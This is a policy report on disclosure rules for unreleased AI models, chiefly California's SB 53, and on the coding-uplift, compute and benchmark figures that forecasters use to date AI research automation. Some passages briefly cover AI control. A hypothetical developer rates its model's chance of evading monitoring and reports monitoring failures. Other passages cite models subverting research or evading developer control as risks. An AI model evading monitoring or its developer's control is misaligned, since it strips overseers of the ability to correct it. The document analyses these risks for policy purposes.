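# Mandated disclosure and public tracking of unreleased AI models

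## What public trackers see and what disclosure rules could add

AI companies use new models internally and release some of them to the public weeks or months later. Until its release, a model is called an internal model. People outside the companies follow AI progress mostly through public trackers, which are databases, indices and dashboards that record indicators such as the computation used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. Trackers mostly cover released models. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require developers of the most capable models to report on them, and some of these requirements cover models in internal use. Government bodies also test certain models before release. Whether this reporting fills the gap in the public record matters a lot to outside forecasters, who estimate when AI will reach given abilities without privileged access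 to any developer's information.

### What trackers record and where they get it

The research group Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 3,700 models for studying trends in the history and future of AI (*Data on AI Models*, 2025). Each row has fields for the model's developer, date, size, chips and training cost. Forecasters and lawmakers most often use the field for training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

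Some developers publish the number of operations used to train a model. When they don't, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* describes estimating it from either the hardware and the length of the training run or the model's design and training data. The database entry for Llama 2 70B, a model whose weights Meta lets the public download, contains both calculations. Meta disclosed that training took 1,720,320 chip-hours. At about 312 trillion operations a second per chip, and assuming the chips did useful work 40% of the time, that comes to 7.7 × 10²³ operations. The second calculation uses a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter (a learned number inside the model) for every token (a fragment of training text). With 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, that gives 8.4 × 10²³. The two estimates differ by about 9%, which is good agreement for this kind of work, but both depend on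 facts that only Meta could supply.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from 59 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, into one number for each of 264 models. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI sorts the benchmark scores by origin: tests it runs itself, leaderboards that other outsiders run, and results that developers report about their own models. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only their best results, and it includes the other two kinds of score partly to offset this. Artificial Analysis, a second tracker, runs every benchmark in its indexes itself, according to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*.

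METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, estimates in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* how long a task each model should be able to complete half the time. It measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A round of testing takes at least one to two weeks.

All of this testing needs access to the model. For a released model, a tracker can buy that access like any other customer.

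### Why an internal model leaves almost no trace

Epoch AI accepts internal models, and its access field has an "Unreleased" value for them. To be included, a model needs "reliable documentation of its existence", along with evidence that it learns from data and was actually trained. Epoch's staff find candidates by watching news coverage, benchmarks and the releases of the main AI companies, none of which would reveal a model that its developer has never mentioned. They aim to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months.

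If an unreleased model became known through a leak or an executive's remark, Epoch AI could add it to its database, but most of the entry would stay blank. Blanks are common even for publicly known models. By Epoch AI's count, 1,429 of 3,731 entries (38%) have a figure for training compute, 15% have a training time and 6% have a cost. Secrecy explains only part of this, since the database includes many minor models and some from before 2010. But secrecy probably explains much of the missing data for the models forecasters care about. A comment in the discussion under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes compute data as much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones. The database also records when a model was published, announced or released, but not when its developer first used it.

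The Capabilities Index is even harder to enter. Epoch leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark scores. Neither Epoch nor an ordinary leaderboard can test a model it cannot access, so the scores would have to come from the developer. But the index takes developers' own numbers for only fourteen benchmarks, mostly older tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag. A company could publish a full page of up-to-date results for an internal model, and the model might still be left out.

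METR sometimes has access to nonpublic models. Its policy is to publish a time horizon "once a model is public", if it has an estimate it can stand behind, and it warns readers not to treat its time horizon page as a complete record of the most capable models. Even released models may lack a measurement. The May 2026 version of the page listed three recent models without one, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

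Trackers did record one unreleased model, Mythos Preview, because Anthropic chose to talk about it publicly. Anthropic announced the model, which has strong hacking abilities, in 2026 without opening it to the general public. The company also published test results for it, and METR added an early version to its page that May.

### Internal use is not the opposite of release

A developer may finish training a model, give it to its own researchers, announce it, offer it to a few partners and sell it to the public on five different dates, and may stop after any of these steps. The developer usually keeps using the model itself after release, so "internal use" here means a developer's use of a model for its own work, including AI research, whether or not others can use it too.

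Researchers draw this boundary in different places. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) note that earlier work counted only systems available exclusively to the company developing them. They instead count any model that carries out tasks that materially shape the company's research, development or infrastructure, such as writing training code or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. Under the earlier definition, a company's duty to report could end on the day it puts a model on sale, even if it is still using that model to build the next one.

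Buck, in *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates that OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal for about seven months after its main training run ended, and o1, its first reasoning model, for ten. For Mythos Preview, the post counts one month between internal deployment and published test results. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, says internal deployment began at least six weeks before the announcement. By either count, the gap is shorter than it was for the older models. Buck attributes this to competition, since a company loses out by holding back a good product.

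### Why the gap matters more than it used to

A delay of some weeks matters because companies test unreleased models and also use them to do AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude, its family of models, was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. The report's chart of code written per person marks "Mythos Preview (internal access)" separately from the later arrival of Mythos Preview. Anthropic also concedes that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this takes evidence from inside the companies. Campbell's (2026) *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that in September the company put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26%.

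Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view of benchmarks in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Most benchmarks test software engineering and leave out other parts of research, such as choosing which ideas to pursue, and a good score may not mean faster work when a real organisation uses the model. A tracker could therefore have complete benchmark results, even for internal models, and still not show how much those models speed up research.

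Outsiders may not be missing much. Buck guesses that, for someone working on AI safety, joining a leading AI company would currently be worth about as much as knowing what outsiders will know 2.5 months from now. This is one well-connected researcher's estimate, though Buck found that company staff gave similar answers. This could change if one company's models speed up its own research enough to put it clearly ahead. That company would be under less pressure to release its models, and insiders' lead could grow just when far more progress happens in 2.5 months than it does today.

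In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants clearly addressed what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep these models internal, and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, and some participants gave reasons to expect otherwise, citing commercial pressure, leaks and the industry's habit of boasting. One participant described a company keeping its strongest model and selling cheaper ones trained from it. Public trackers would then keep adding new models but miss the strongest one.

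### Who holds what

Four parties have different levels of access to information about an unreleased model. The developer has the model, the logs and the staff. A regulator, such as California's Office of Emergency Services or the EU's AI Office, receives what the law requires the developer to send. A contracted evaluator gets access by agreement, and that access is sometimes very deep. The public, including forecasters, gets what the other three publish.

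Companies can limit how much of an evaluator's knowledge reaches the public. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information could appear in the public version. Any of them could have dropped out without METR telling anyone. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

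### Five questions to ask of a disclosure rule

A rule can fail a forecaster at several separate points, so it helps to put the same questions to each one.

1. What triggers it? A duty that begins at release cannot reveal an internal model. Other triggers are a training-compute threshold, the start of internal use, a date in the calendar, or an accident, such as the breach of the Hugging Face platform in July 2026 that involved an unreleased OpenAI model. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point to a perverse case: if only a risk assessment triggers the duty, and the law sets no minimum for assessments, a company can report less by assessing less.

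2. What must the developer report? Charnock and colleagues list candidates that range from benchmark scores, and the share of a company's computing that goes to its internal models, to descriptions of safeguards and of who may use the model. They also observe that neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models specifies what developers should disclose or make public about internal deployments.

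3. Who receives it? Some state laws limit the passing on of what companies report about internal use, which Arnold and Llerena find hard to understand, since the federal government is often better placed to act on it. Chan and colleagues favour confidential reporting to governments for several sensitive measures, perhaps in the form of industry-wide totals.

4. How soon? If Buck's 2.5 months is about right, a report that becomes public a quarter after the event will mostly contain things that well-connected outsiders have already picked up.

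5. Does it contain a number that means the same thing at every company? Chan and colleagues cite Google's figure that AI generates 50% of its new code, and Anthropic's figure is above 80%. These look like two readings of one dial. But no common rule settles what counts as AI-written, and the two companies were not reporting for the same month. Measures that protect trade secrets can cause the same trouble. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish normalised compute figures in place of detailed ones. A series that stands at 1 in January and 3 in June shows how fast one company's computing grew, and gives no clue whether it has more than its rival.

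The answers can leave a regulator and a forecaster in very different positions, as an invented example shows. A developer called Norvane must send a state agency a confidential summary every three months. In April it writes that its researchers have used a new, unannounced model since February to write training code and run experiments. It describes the model as "substantially more capable" than the one on sale. Norvane's safety team rates the chance that the model could evade monitoring as low. The monitoring system failed twice, for several hours each time, and engineers have fixed the fault. A human must approve every change the model proposes to the training of its successor.

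This report is useful to the agency because its officials learn that the model exists, what it does, who checks its work and where the controls failed, and they know what to ask about next. The forecaster learns nothing from it because the summary is confidential.

If the agency published the full summary, Epoch could add a row for the model, mark it "Unreleased" and leave training compute blank, but the index would have no scores to work with. The phrase "substantially more capable" might mean a small improvement at Norvane and a large one at a competitor. The summary also omits the coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses that figure as an input to its forecast. A single added line with the model's training compute and its scores on four current benchmarks would help the forecaster more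 than another twenty pages about monitoring, though it would matter little to the agency, which wanted to know whether the controls held.

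## The numbers forecasters need and how much each one matters

To estimate how soon AI will automate AI research, a forecaster needs to know how much AI already speeds up the people doing that research. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, bases its forecasts on a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI for coding. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the project published a simple model for estimating when this will happen. Its only inputs are how much AI speeds up coding today (the "uplift"), how fast that uplift is growing, and how large it must be to reach the milestone. Companies could measure the first two, so the model also gives an idea of how useful it would be to publish them.

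### How the model turns uplift into a date

An uplift of 1x means that AI adds nothing, so AI's contribution is the uplift minus 1. Lifland and colleagues assume that this contribution grows exponentially. If U_now is today's uplift, U_AC is the uplift at the Automated Coder milestone and d is the doubling time in months, then:

months to Automated Coder = d × log₂((U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1))

The logarithm is the number of doublings that remain. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the three co-authors, puts today's uplift at 2x, the doubling time at 5 months and the milestone at 20x. On those numbers, AI's contribution has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows this case and four others, all counted from August 2026 with the milestone at 20x.

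| Uplift now | Doubling time | Doublings left | Months left | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4x | 3.5 months | 2.7 | 9 | May 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 4x | 5 months | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |

The 9-month case uses figures from Anthropic's staff surveys, and the 33-month case takes its uplift from an experiment by METR. The two dates are two years apart.

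The forecast time to the milestone is proportional to the doubling time, so in Kokotajlo's case each extra month of doubling time delays the milestone by a little over four months. Present uplift matters most when it is close to 1x. With a five-month doubling time, raising present uplift from 1.04x to 1.2x brings the milestone almost 12 months closer, while raising it from 2x to 4x brings it 8 months closer. This is a problem for forecasters because a 4% speed-up and a 20% speed-up are hard to tell apart in practice.

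The 20x figure is a judgement. The project's full model puts the milestone at 32x in the median case, but Kokotajlo goes lower because that model doesn't account for using AI on coding tasks that AI does less efficiently than people. Using 32x would add three and a half months. A commenter on the post made the deeper objection that, at 20x, a company that gives up its AI keeps a twentieth of its output, while one that gives up its engineers keeps only what the AI can do alone, which could be nothing. The full model deals with this by estimating when AI could do the whole range of coding tasks. The simple version has no such step, so a high uplift could come well before the milestone.

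The simple model also holds the doubling time constant, while in the full model it shortens as AI takes over more tasks and responds to changes in the supply of computing. All the dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. In August, after weighing everything, Kokotajlo gave a median of November 2027, Brendan Halstead gave January 2029 and Eli Lifland gave January 2030. Lifland's 10th and 90th percentiles were June 2027 and October 2070.

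### How large is the uplift now?

METR's experiments produced the lowest estimates. In early 2025, it found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks with AI. For the follow-up, which began that August, METR (2026) collected data from 57 developers working on their own projects. The developers described each task in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten developers from the original study and 4% less among the 47 new ones. These are speed-ups of about 1.2x and 1.04x, the range that Lifland and colleagues use. Both confidence intervals extend to 9% more time, so neither result rules out zero effect.

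METR calls its own data unreliable and thinks the data probably understate the speed-up. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers running several AI agents at once struggled to say how long a task had taken. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time, against 6% overall. That fits METR's suspicion, though no reanalysis can recover the tasks that developers never submitted. The experiment also covered open-source developers in late 2025, while the forecasting model is about engineers at AI companies, who may have better tools. Kokotajlo treats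 1.04x as roughly a lower bound.

Anthropic's staff gave the highest estimate. In the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, which reports the model's test results, Anthropic put the geometric mean of its technical staff's answers at around 4x, compared with having no AI. The company said it took the figure seriously, but that faster work on individual tasks does not speed up research by the same factor, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than 2x, and that reaching 2x would take roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing.

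In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt complains that almost nothing is public about how Anthropic ran this survey, and that "productivity uplift" could mean several things. It could mean how much faster everyone would have to work without AI to be as useful to the company as they are now, or how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. The second number can be much higher. With AI, an engineer might take an hour to build a charting tool that would have taken two days by hand. That is a large speed-up, but without AI the engineer wouldn't have built the tool at all.

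A survey by METR (2026) suggests that the wording of the question matters a lot. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much they gained from using AI. The median answer was 3x for speed but 1.4x to 2x for the value of their work, depending on the question. METR describes Anthropic's survey as a 130-person Slack poll, and guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys were thinking of the tasks they now do with AI, which would inflate their answers. METR's own respondents were a convenience sample, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. METR's staff, who know its research on how people overrate these gains, reported the lowest gains in value of any group.

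Greenblatt publicly guesses, with low confidence, that AI assistance was worth about a 1.55x speed-up of all Anthropic's staff, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. Lifland and colleagues cite a private estimate from him of 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole, and presume that the figure for coding would be higher. Readers cannot check the reasoning behind the private estimate, but an informed outsider's estimate so far below 4x is still some evidence against that figure. Greenblatt says that if he came to believe the true speed-up was 4x, his median forecast for the Automated Coder would drop from about four years away to 1.3.

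Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose conclusions some colleagues dispute, tried to avoid surveys. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI had sped up only the coding. In a standard economic model, their total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. Kwa also varied how easily extra code can stand in for other research work, and the result barely changed over a wide range.

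The quality of the code matters more. If AI uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, a rough figure from METR's early experiment, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4x. After also allowing for AI speeding up low-stakes code more than important code, Kwa gets an uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x for a researcher's *whole* output, while the basic version of the calculation gives 8x for coding alone. Entering 8x in the formula, with a five-month doubling time, would put the Automated Coder seven months away. Forecasters therefore need to know how a company defines uplift as much as they need the number itself.

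### How fast is it growing?

Kokotajlo's estimate of the growth rate starts from two Anthropic surveys. The earlier one is in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025. Seven staff members each spent over two hours trying the model on their own research tasks. Six estimated the productivity gain: 15%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40% and about 100%. The median is 25%, or 1.25x. Four of the seven said most of the gain came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, rather than from the new model's advantage over its predecessor.

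Going from 1.25x to 4x multiplies AI's contribution by twelve, from 0.25 to 3. That is 3.6 doublings in seven months, or one about every two months. Lifland and colleagues thought this was too fast because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term capability trend. They instead used the date when a model on the trend would have reached the same level, which lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who felt that growth was slower.

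The comparison has other weak points. It compares the median of six answers with the geometric mean of a much larger poll. Using the geometric mean of the six, 1.35x, would lengthen the corrected doubling time from 3.5 months to 4. Anthropic also began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, before announcing it on 7 April, according to a footnote by the AI Futures Project. Counting to the February date shortens the interval to about five months and the uncorrected doubling time to 1.4 months.

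*The Memo* (2026), a newsletter, quotes another survey from between the two, published in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Staff estimates ran from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or 2x. The median rose from 1.25x in September to 2x in February, so the gain over 1x doubled twice in about five months. The medians therefore point to fast growth even without Mythos Preview, though the samples were tiny. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* counts 16 people in the staff survey that Anthropic mainly relied on to judge the risks of Opus 4.6.

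The 349 workers METR surveyed recalled an uplift of 1.3x in March 2025 and reported 2x a year later, so the gain above 1x doubled about every seven months. If that rate continued from today's 2x, the Automated Coder would be 29 months away. But the same workers expected only 2.5x by March 2027, so they did not expect the trend to continue. Most of them work outside the leading AI companies, and the 1.3x figure relies on their memory of the year before.

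Lifland and colleagues accept that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argue that this does not distort the growth rate much unless the bias has been growing. That holds if staff always report, say, twice the true gain, but not if they overstate it by a fixed amount. Developers in METR's early-2025 study overestimated AI's effect on their working time by about 40 percentage points. Subtracting that much from the September 2025 figure of 1.25x would mean that AI is slowing people down, so there would be no doubling time to calculate. The September 2025 figure is too close to 1x to be a good starting point for a trend.

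### Scores, computing, delay and revenue

The project's full model also uses capability scores. Its main scale is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and the project estimated that the frontier was at 161 in August 2026 and rising 15 points a year. Its older method used METR's time horizons. Scores can change a forecast substantially. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new METR data on Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Opus 4.6 and lowered the time horizon he thought the milestone would need from three years to one. All three models were publicly available, so this revision did not require a disclosure rule.

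An unreleased model is harder to place on a capability index. Anthropic scored Mythos Preview on its own version of Epoch AI's index, which includes internal benchmarks, and warned that the scores are not directly comparable to the public ones. Capability had been improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic split the trend, and few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model precisely. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a forecaster's newsletter post, converted the jump in score into time horizons and got 2.86 doublings, from 12 hours to 87. This was reasonable to try with the data available, but the result combines the uncertainty in Anthropic's score with that of the conversion.

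Training compute helps explain a score. In the project's model, every tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of points to the index, and better methods add more. If an internal model scores ten points higher than the last one, a forecaster would like to know whether the company found better methods or just used more compute. Any effect of AI researchers would show up first in better methods. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research, but conceded that this was the evidence it was least able to substantiate publicly. Halstead says that the input series for the project's model, including computing, had not been updated since December 2025.

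The delay before release has mattered less so far. If the best internal model is always six weeks ahead of the best announced one, a forecast that uses announced models will be about six weeks late. A changing delay is a bigger problem. If a company went from holding models back for one month to seven, outsiders would see half a year of slow progress even if the company's actual progress hadn't slowed.

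Revenue is the project's third way of dating the milestone. Leading AI companies' revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the forecasters extend that curve to the revenue they expect a company to have when it first reaches the Automated Coder. Lipschultz and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*, report revenue equivalent to $46 billion a year. But revenue also depends on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers and how much profit it makes on each sale. The uplift, time-horizon and revenue methods all gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues find somewhat encouraging. However, they say they may have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his inputs.

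### What companies must publish, and what researchers want from them

Revenue is the only one of these inputs that companies may have a general legal duty to publish, under the securities law that applies to companies selling shares to the public. The AI laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU do not require companies to publish a figure for coding uplift or its growth. The EU's code of practice includes training compute in a form meant for regulators, and California receives its summaries of internal use in confidence. A company may publish benchmark scores when it releases a model, but no law requires it to publish scores for an unreleased model or the date its staff began using that model.

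Chan and colleagues go further, proposing 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and with what effects. Several would help with the problems above. Time-tracking software could show how researchers divide their days, replacing Kwa's assumption that they spent half their time coding. Measuring how much less computing is needed each year to reach a given score would separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger budgets. Chan and colleagues also want companies to record how they divide their computing between activities, and what share of research spending goes on computing rather than people. They would have companies report both in confidence, along with measures such as AI's part in major decisions and its attempts to subvert research, so forecasters would get at most an industry-wide total.

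Other requests concern the surveys. METR wants companies to ask about the value of work as well as its speed, and to ask managers or productivity researchers, who may judge it better than the people using the tools. Greenblatt wants Anthropic to publish its exact question, how long people spent answering, and its leaders' own estimate of the uplift. Ideally, he says, an outside body would run the same survey at every company. Kwa asks companies to collect better data on code than line counts.

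*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic has reported figures on contributors' productivity, AI's role in development, human oversight of AI agents and the resources they use. The company has not said what value of any of these figures would make it slow down.

Ranked by how far each would narrow the date of the Automated Coder, the most useful disclosures would be:

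1. **Coding uplift, surveyed every quarter with the question printed in full.** A single series would supply both present uplift and its growth rate. With a five-month doubling time, the gap between 1.2x and 4x is worth about 20 months. With uplift at 2x, the gap between doubling times of 3.5 and 7 months is worth 15.

2. **How staff divide their time, and how much useful code they produce.** These figures would let outsiders check the survey against something other than opinion. They come second because turning them into an uplift still takes a model like Kwa's.

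3. **The date staff first used each model, with its scores on benchmarks that outsiders also run.** For Mythos Preview the date would have corrected a forecast by about six weeks. It would become much more valuable if companies started keeping their best models for longer.

4. **Training compute, and the split of computing between research and customers.** This would help a forecaster judge whether a jump in capability is likely to continue, but would say little about how much AI is helping researchers today.

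5. **More detailed revenue figures.** Forecasters already have usable totals for Anthropic, and the weak link is guessing what revenue an Automated Coder would bring in, which no company can disclose in advance.

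## California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, on 29 September 2025. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that follow it closely. SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how they manage catastrophic risk, and a transparency report on each new model they deploy. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, which the public does not see.

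### Who has to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold is about 130 times Epoch AI's lower estimate of the operations used to train Llama 2 70B. The total includes the original training run and any later adjustment through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

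A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the law can apply to it long before any release. The threshold determines who must report, but a company doesn't have to announce that training has started or that a model has passed the threshold.

Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, including their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only they have to publish a framework, summarise their risk assessments and report to the state on internal use. A frontier developer with less revenue has to publish a few basic facts when it deploys a model, and to report critical safety incidents.

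The revenue test could miss a company that forecasters would very much want to know about. Suppose a start-up raises several billion dollars from investors, trains a model well above the compute threshold, and uses it only for its own AI research. The start-up would not count as a large developer because it has no revenue, and it would not have to publish a transparency report because it has not deployed the model. Neither the state nor the public would receive a document about the model unless something went badly wrong.

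Industry groups also disliked the revenue test, but because they thought small companies could build risky models too. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for an 11 September hearing, quotes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups made this argument, giving the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. An expert working group convened by the governor had given a similar warning. Lawmakers wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million late in the process.

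By January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change these definitions. It must consider whether outsiders can verify which companies and models the law covers. Outsiders often can't, because coverage depends on training compute, which is often missing from Epoch AI's database.

### What "deploy" means

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. Deploying a model means letting a third party use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software. Access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count.

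A company could therefore let every employee use a model for a year without deploying it. Lending the model to METR or a government laboratory for testing would not count as deployment either. A private preview for a handful of customers would count, so a report can appear before a model goes on general sale. The law doesn't define "third party", so it is unclear whether sharing a model with a sister company is deployment.

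The definition also matters if a company keeps its strongest model to itself and sells cheaper ones trained from it. The company would have to publish a transparency report on each new cheaper model whose own training took more than 10²⁶ operations, but not on the stronger model. SB 53 doesn't specify whether the cheaper model's total includes the computing that the stronger one used to generate training data for it. If that computing is excluded, the cheaper model could fall below the threshold, and the company wouldn't have to publish a report on either model.

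Developers must also publish a report when they deploy a "substantially modified" version of an existing model. Each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. One company could treat an upgrade as a new model while another treats a similar one as routine maintenance, so counting reports would make the first company appear to have made more progress.

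### What the public documents contain

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics. Seven concern its models in general: technical standards, capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, updates to the framework, incidents and internal governance. The other three are directly about internal models. The developer must explain how it reviews risks before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively" inside the company, a word the law doesn't define. It must explain how it protects unreleased models' weights, the learned numbers someone would need to steal to run a copy. It must also explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

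Developers must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. None of this requires them to mention a particular model. If a company added stricter rules for models that carry out AI research, a forecaster might take that as a sign that it has a new model that needs them, but the company might just be planning ahead.

The transparency report covers a specific model. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and anything else they did to follow their framework. Developers can put all this in the model's system card.

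Such documents may contain policies ("We test every model's hacking ability before staff use it widely"), conclusions about risk ("This model does not reach our threshold for dangerous hacking ability"), and measurements ("This model completed 41 of 60 hacking tasks"). SB 53 requires policies and summaries of risk conclusions. It doesn't require measurements, though companies may include them and the law encourages companies to match or exceed the industry's best practice.

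| Required content | Kind of information | What a tracker could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Framework: thresholds, safeguards, approach to internal use | Policy | Nothing about a particular model |
| Report: release date | Fact | A date |
| Report: languages and kinds of output | Fact | Categories such as "text" or "images" |
| Report: intended uses and restrictions | Policy | Possibly the type of access |
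| Report: summary of risk assessments and their results | Risk conclusion | A label that only makes sense for that company |
| Report: involvement of outside evaluators | Fact | Yes or no, and perhaps how much |

Risk conclusions can still be useful to a close reader. The same Assembly committee's analysis for a July hearing, also titled *SB 53* (2025), quotes two examples that companies published before the law existed. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "early warning" threshold for cyberattacks, and thought that versions from the next few months might be able to cut the cost of a serious attack by a factor of ten or more. OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to gain that ability soon.

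Outsiders rarely get a company's predictions about its own future models, as they did in both statements, but such predictions are hard to turn into data. A tracker couldn't plot these two on one scale, because Google's threshold was about the cost of cyberattacks and OpenAI's was about help for novices in biology. Even for the same danger, two companies may use different tests.

The assessments are also limited to catastrophic risks. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. Speeding up AI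 research is not on the list. A company might mention that its engineers had become ten times faster when explaining how a model could escape control, but the law doesn't require it to assess the speed-up itself.

### Redactions and omissions

SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let California's Attorney General request unredacted copies of companies' records. SB 53 has no equivalent clause.

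Describing a redaction can itself inform readers. If a developer notes that it has removed a training-compute figure as a trade secret, readers at least learn that it considered the figure relevant to the document. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, objected in July 2025 that describing redactions could expose sensitive business strategies. In September, the three trade groups were still asking that companies not have to justify their redactions.

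Large developers should rarely need to redact their risk assessments because the final law only requires summaries of them. A company that leaves a test score out of a summary hasn't redacted it, so the company doesn't have to describe or justify the omission. If one company's report has fewer numbers than another's, readers can't tell whether that company did less testing or just wrote a shorter summary.

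### The internal-use risk summary

SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risks from its internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and gives to the office in writing, and the law sets no maximum interval.

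It also requires no specific details beyond the summary. The developer doesn't have to name the model, describe what staff use it for, or give its training compute, test scores or date of first use. A company with several internal models could apparently cover them all in a single summary.

Arnold and Llerena's warning that a company can report less by assessing less partly applies to SB 53. The law requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it assesses risks from internal use, and to comply with that framework, so it can't promise regular assessments and then quietly stop. But the developer writes the framework itself, which gives it a lot of freedom over how often and how thoroughly it assesses its models.

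Quarterly reporting is slow compared with recent gaps between internal use and announcement. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally 42 days before announcing it. If a company left the same gap, sent summaries every 91 days, and was equally likely to begin using a new model on any day, there would be a 54% chance that the public heard about the model before the state received its next scheduled summary. The law also mentions written updates "as appropriate", so a company might report sooner. The summaries would be much more useful to the state if companies kept models internal for many months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

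The public cannot request the summaries because SB 53 exempts them from California's Public Records Act, which normally gives people access to documents that state agencies hold. The Office of Emergency Services must also restrict access to people with a specific need to know. The law requires the office to report annually on critical safety incidents, but not on the summaries.

### How a public report became a confidential one

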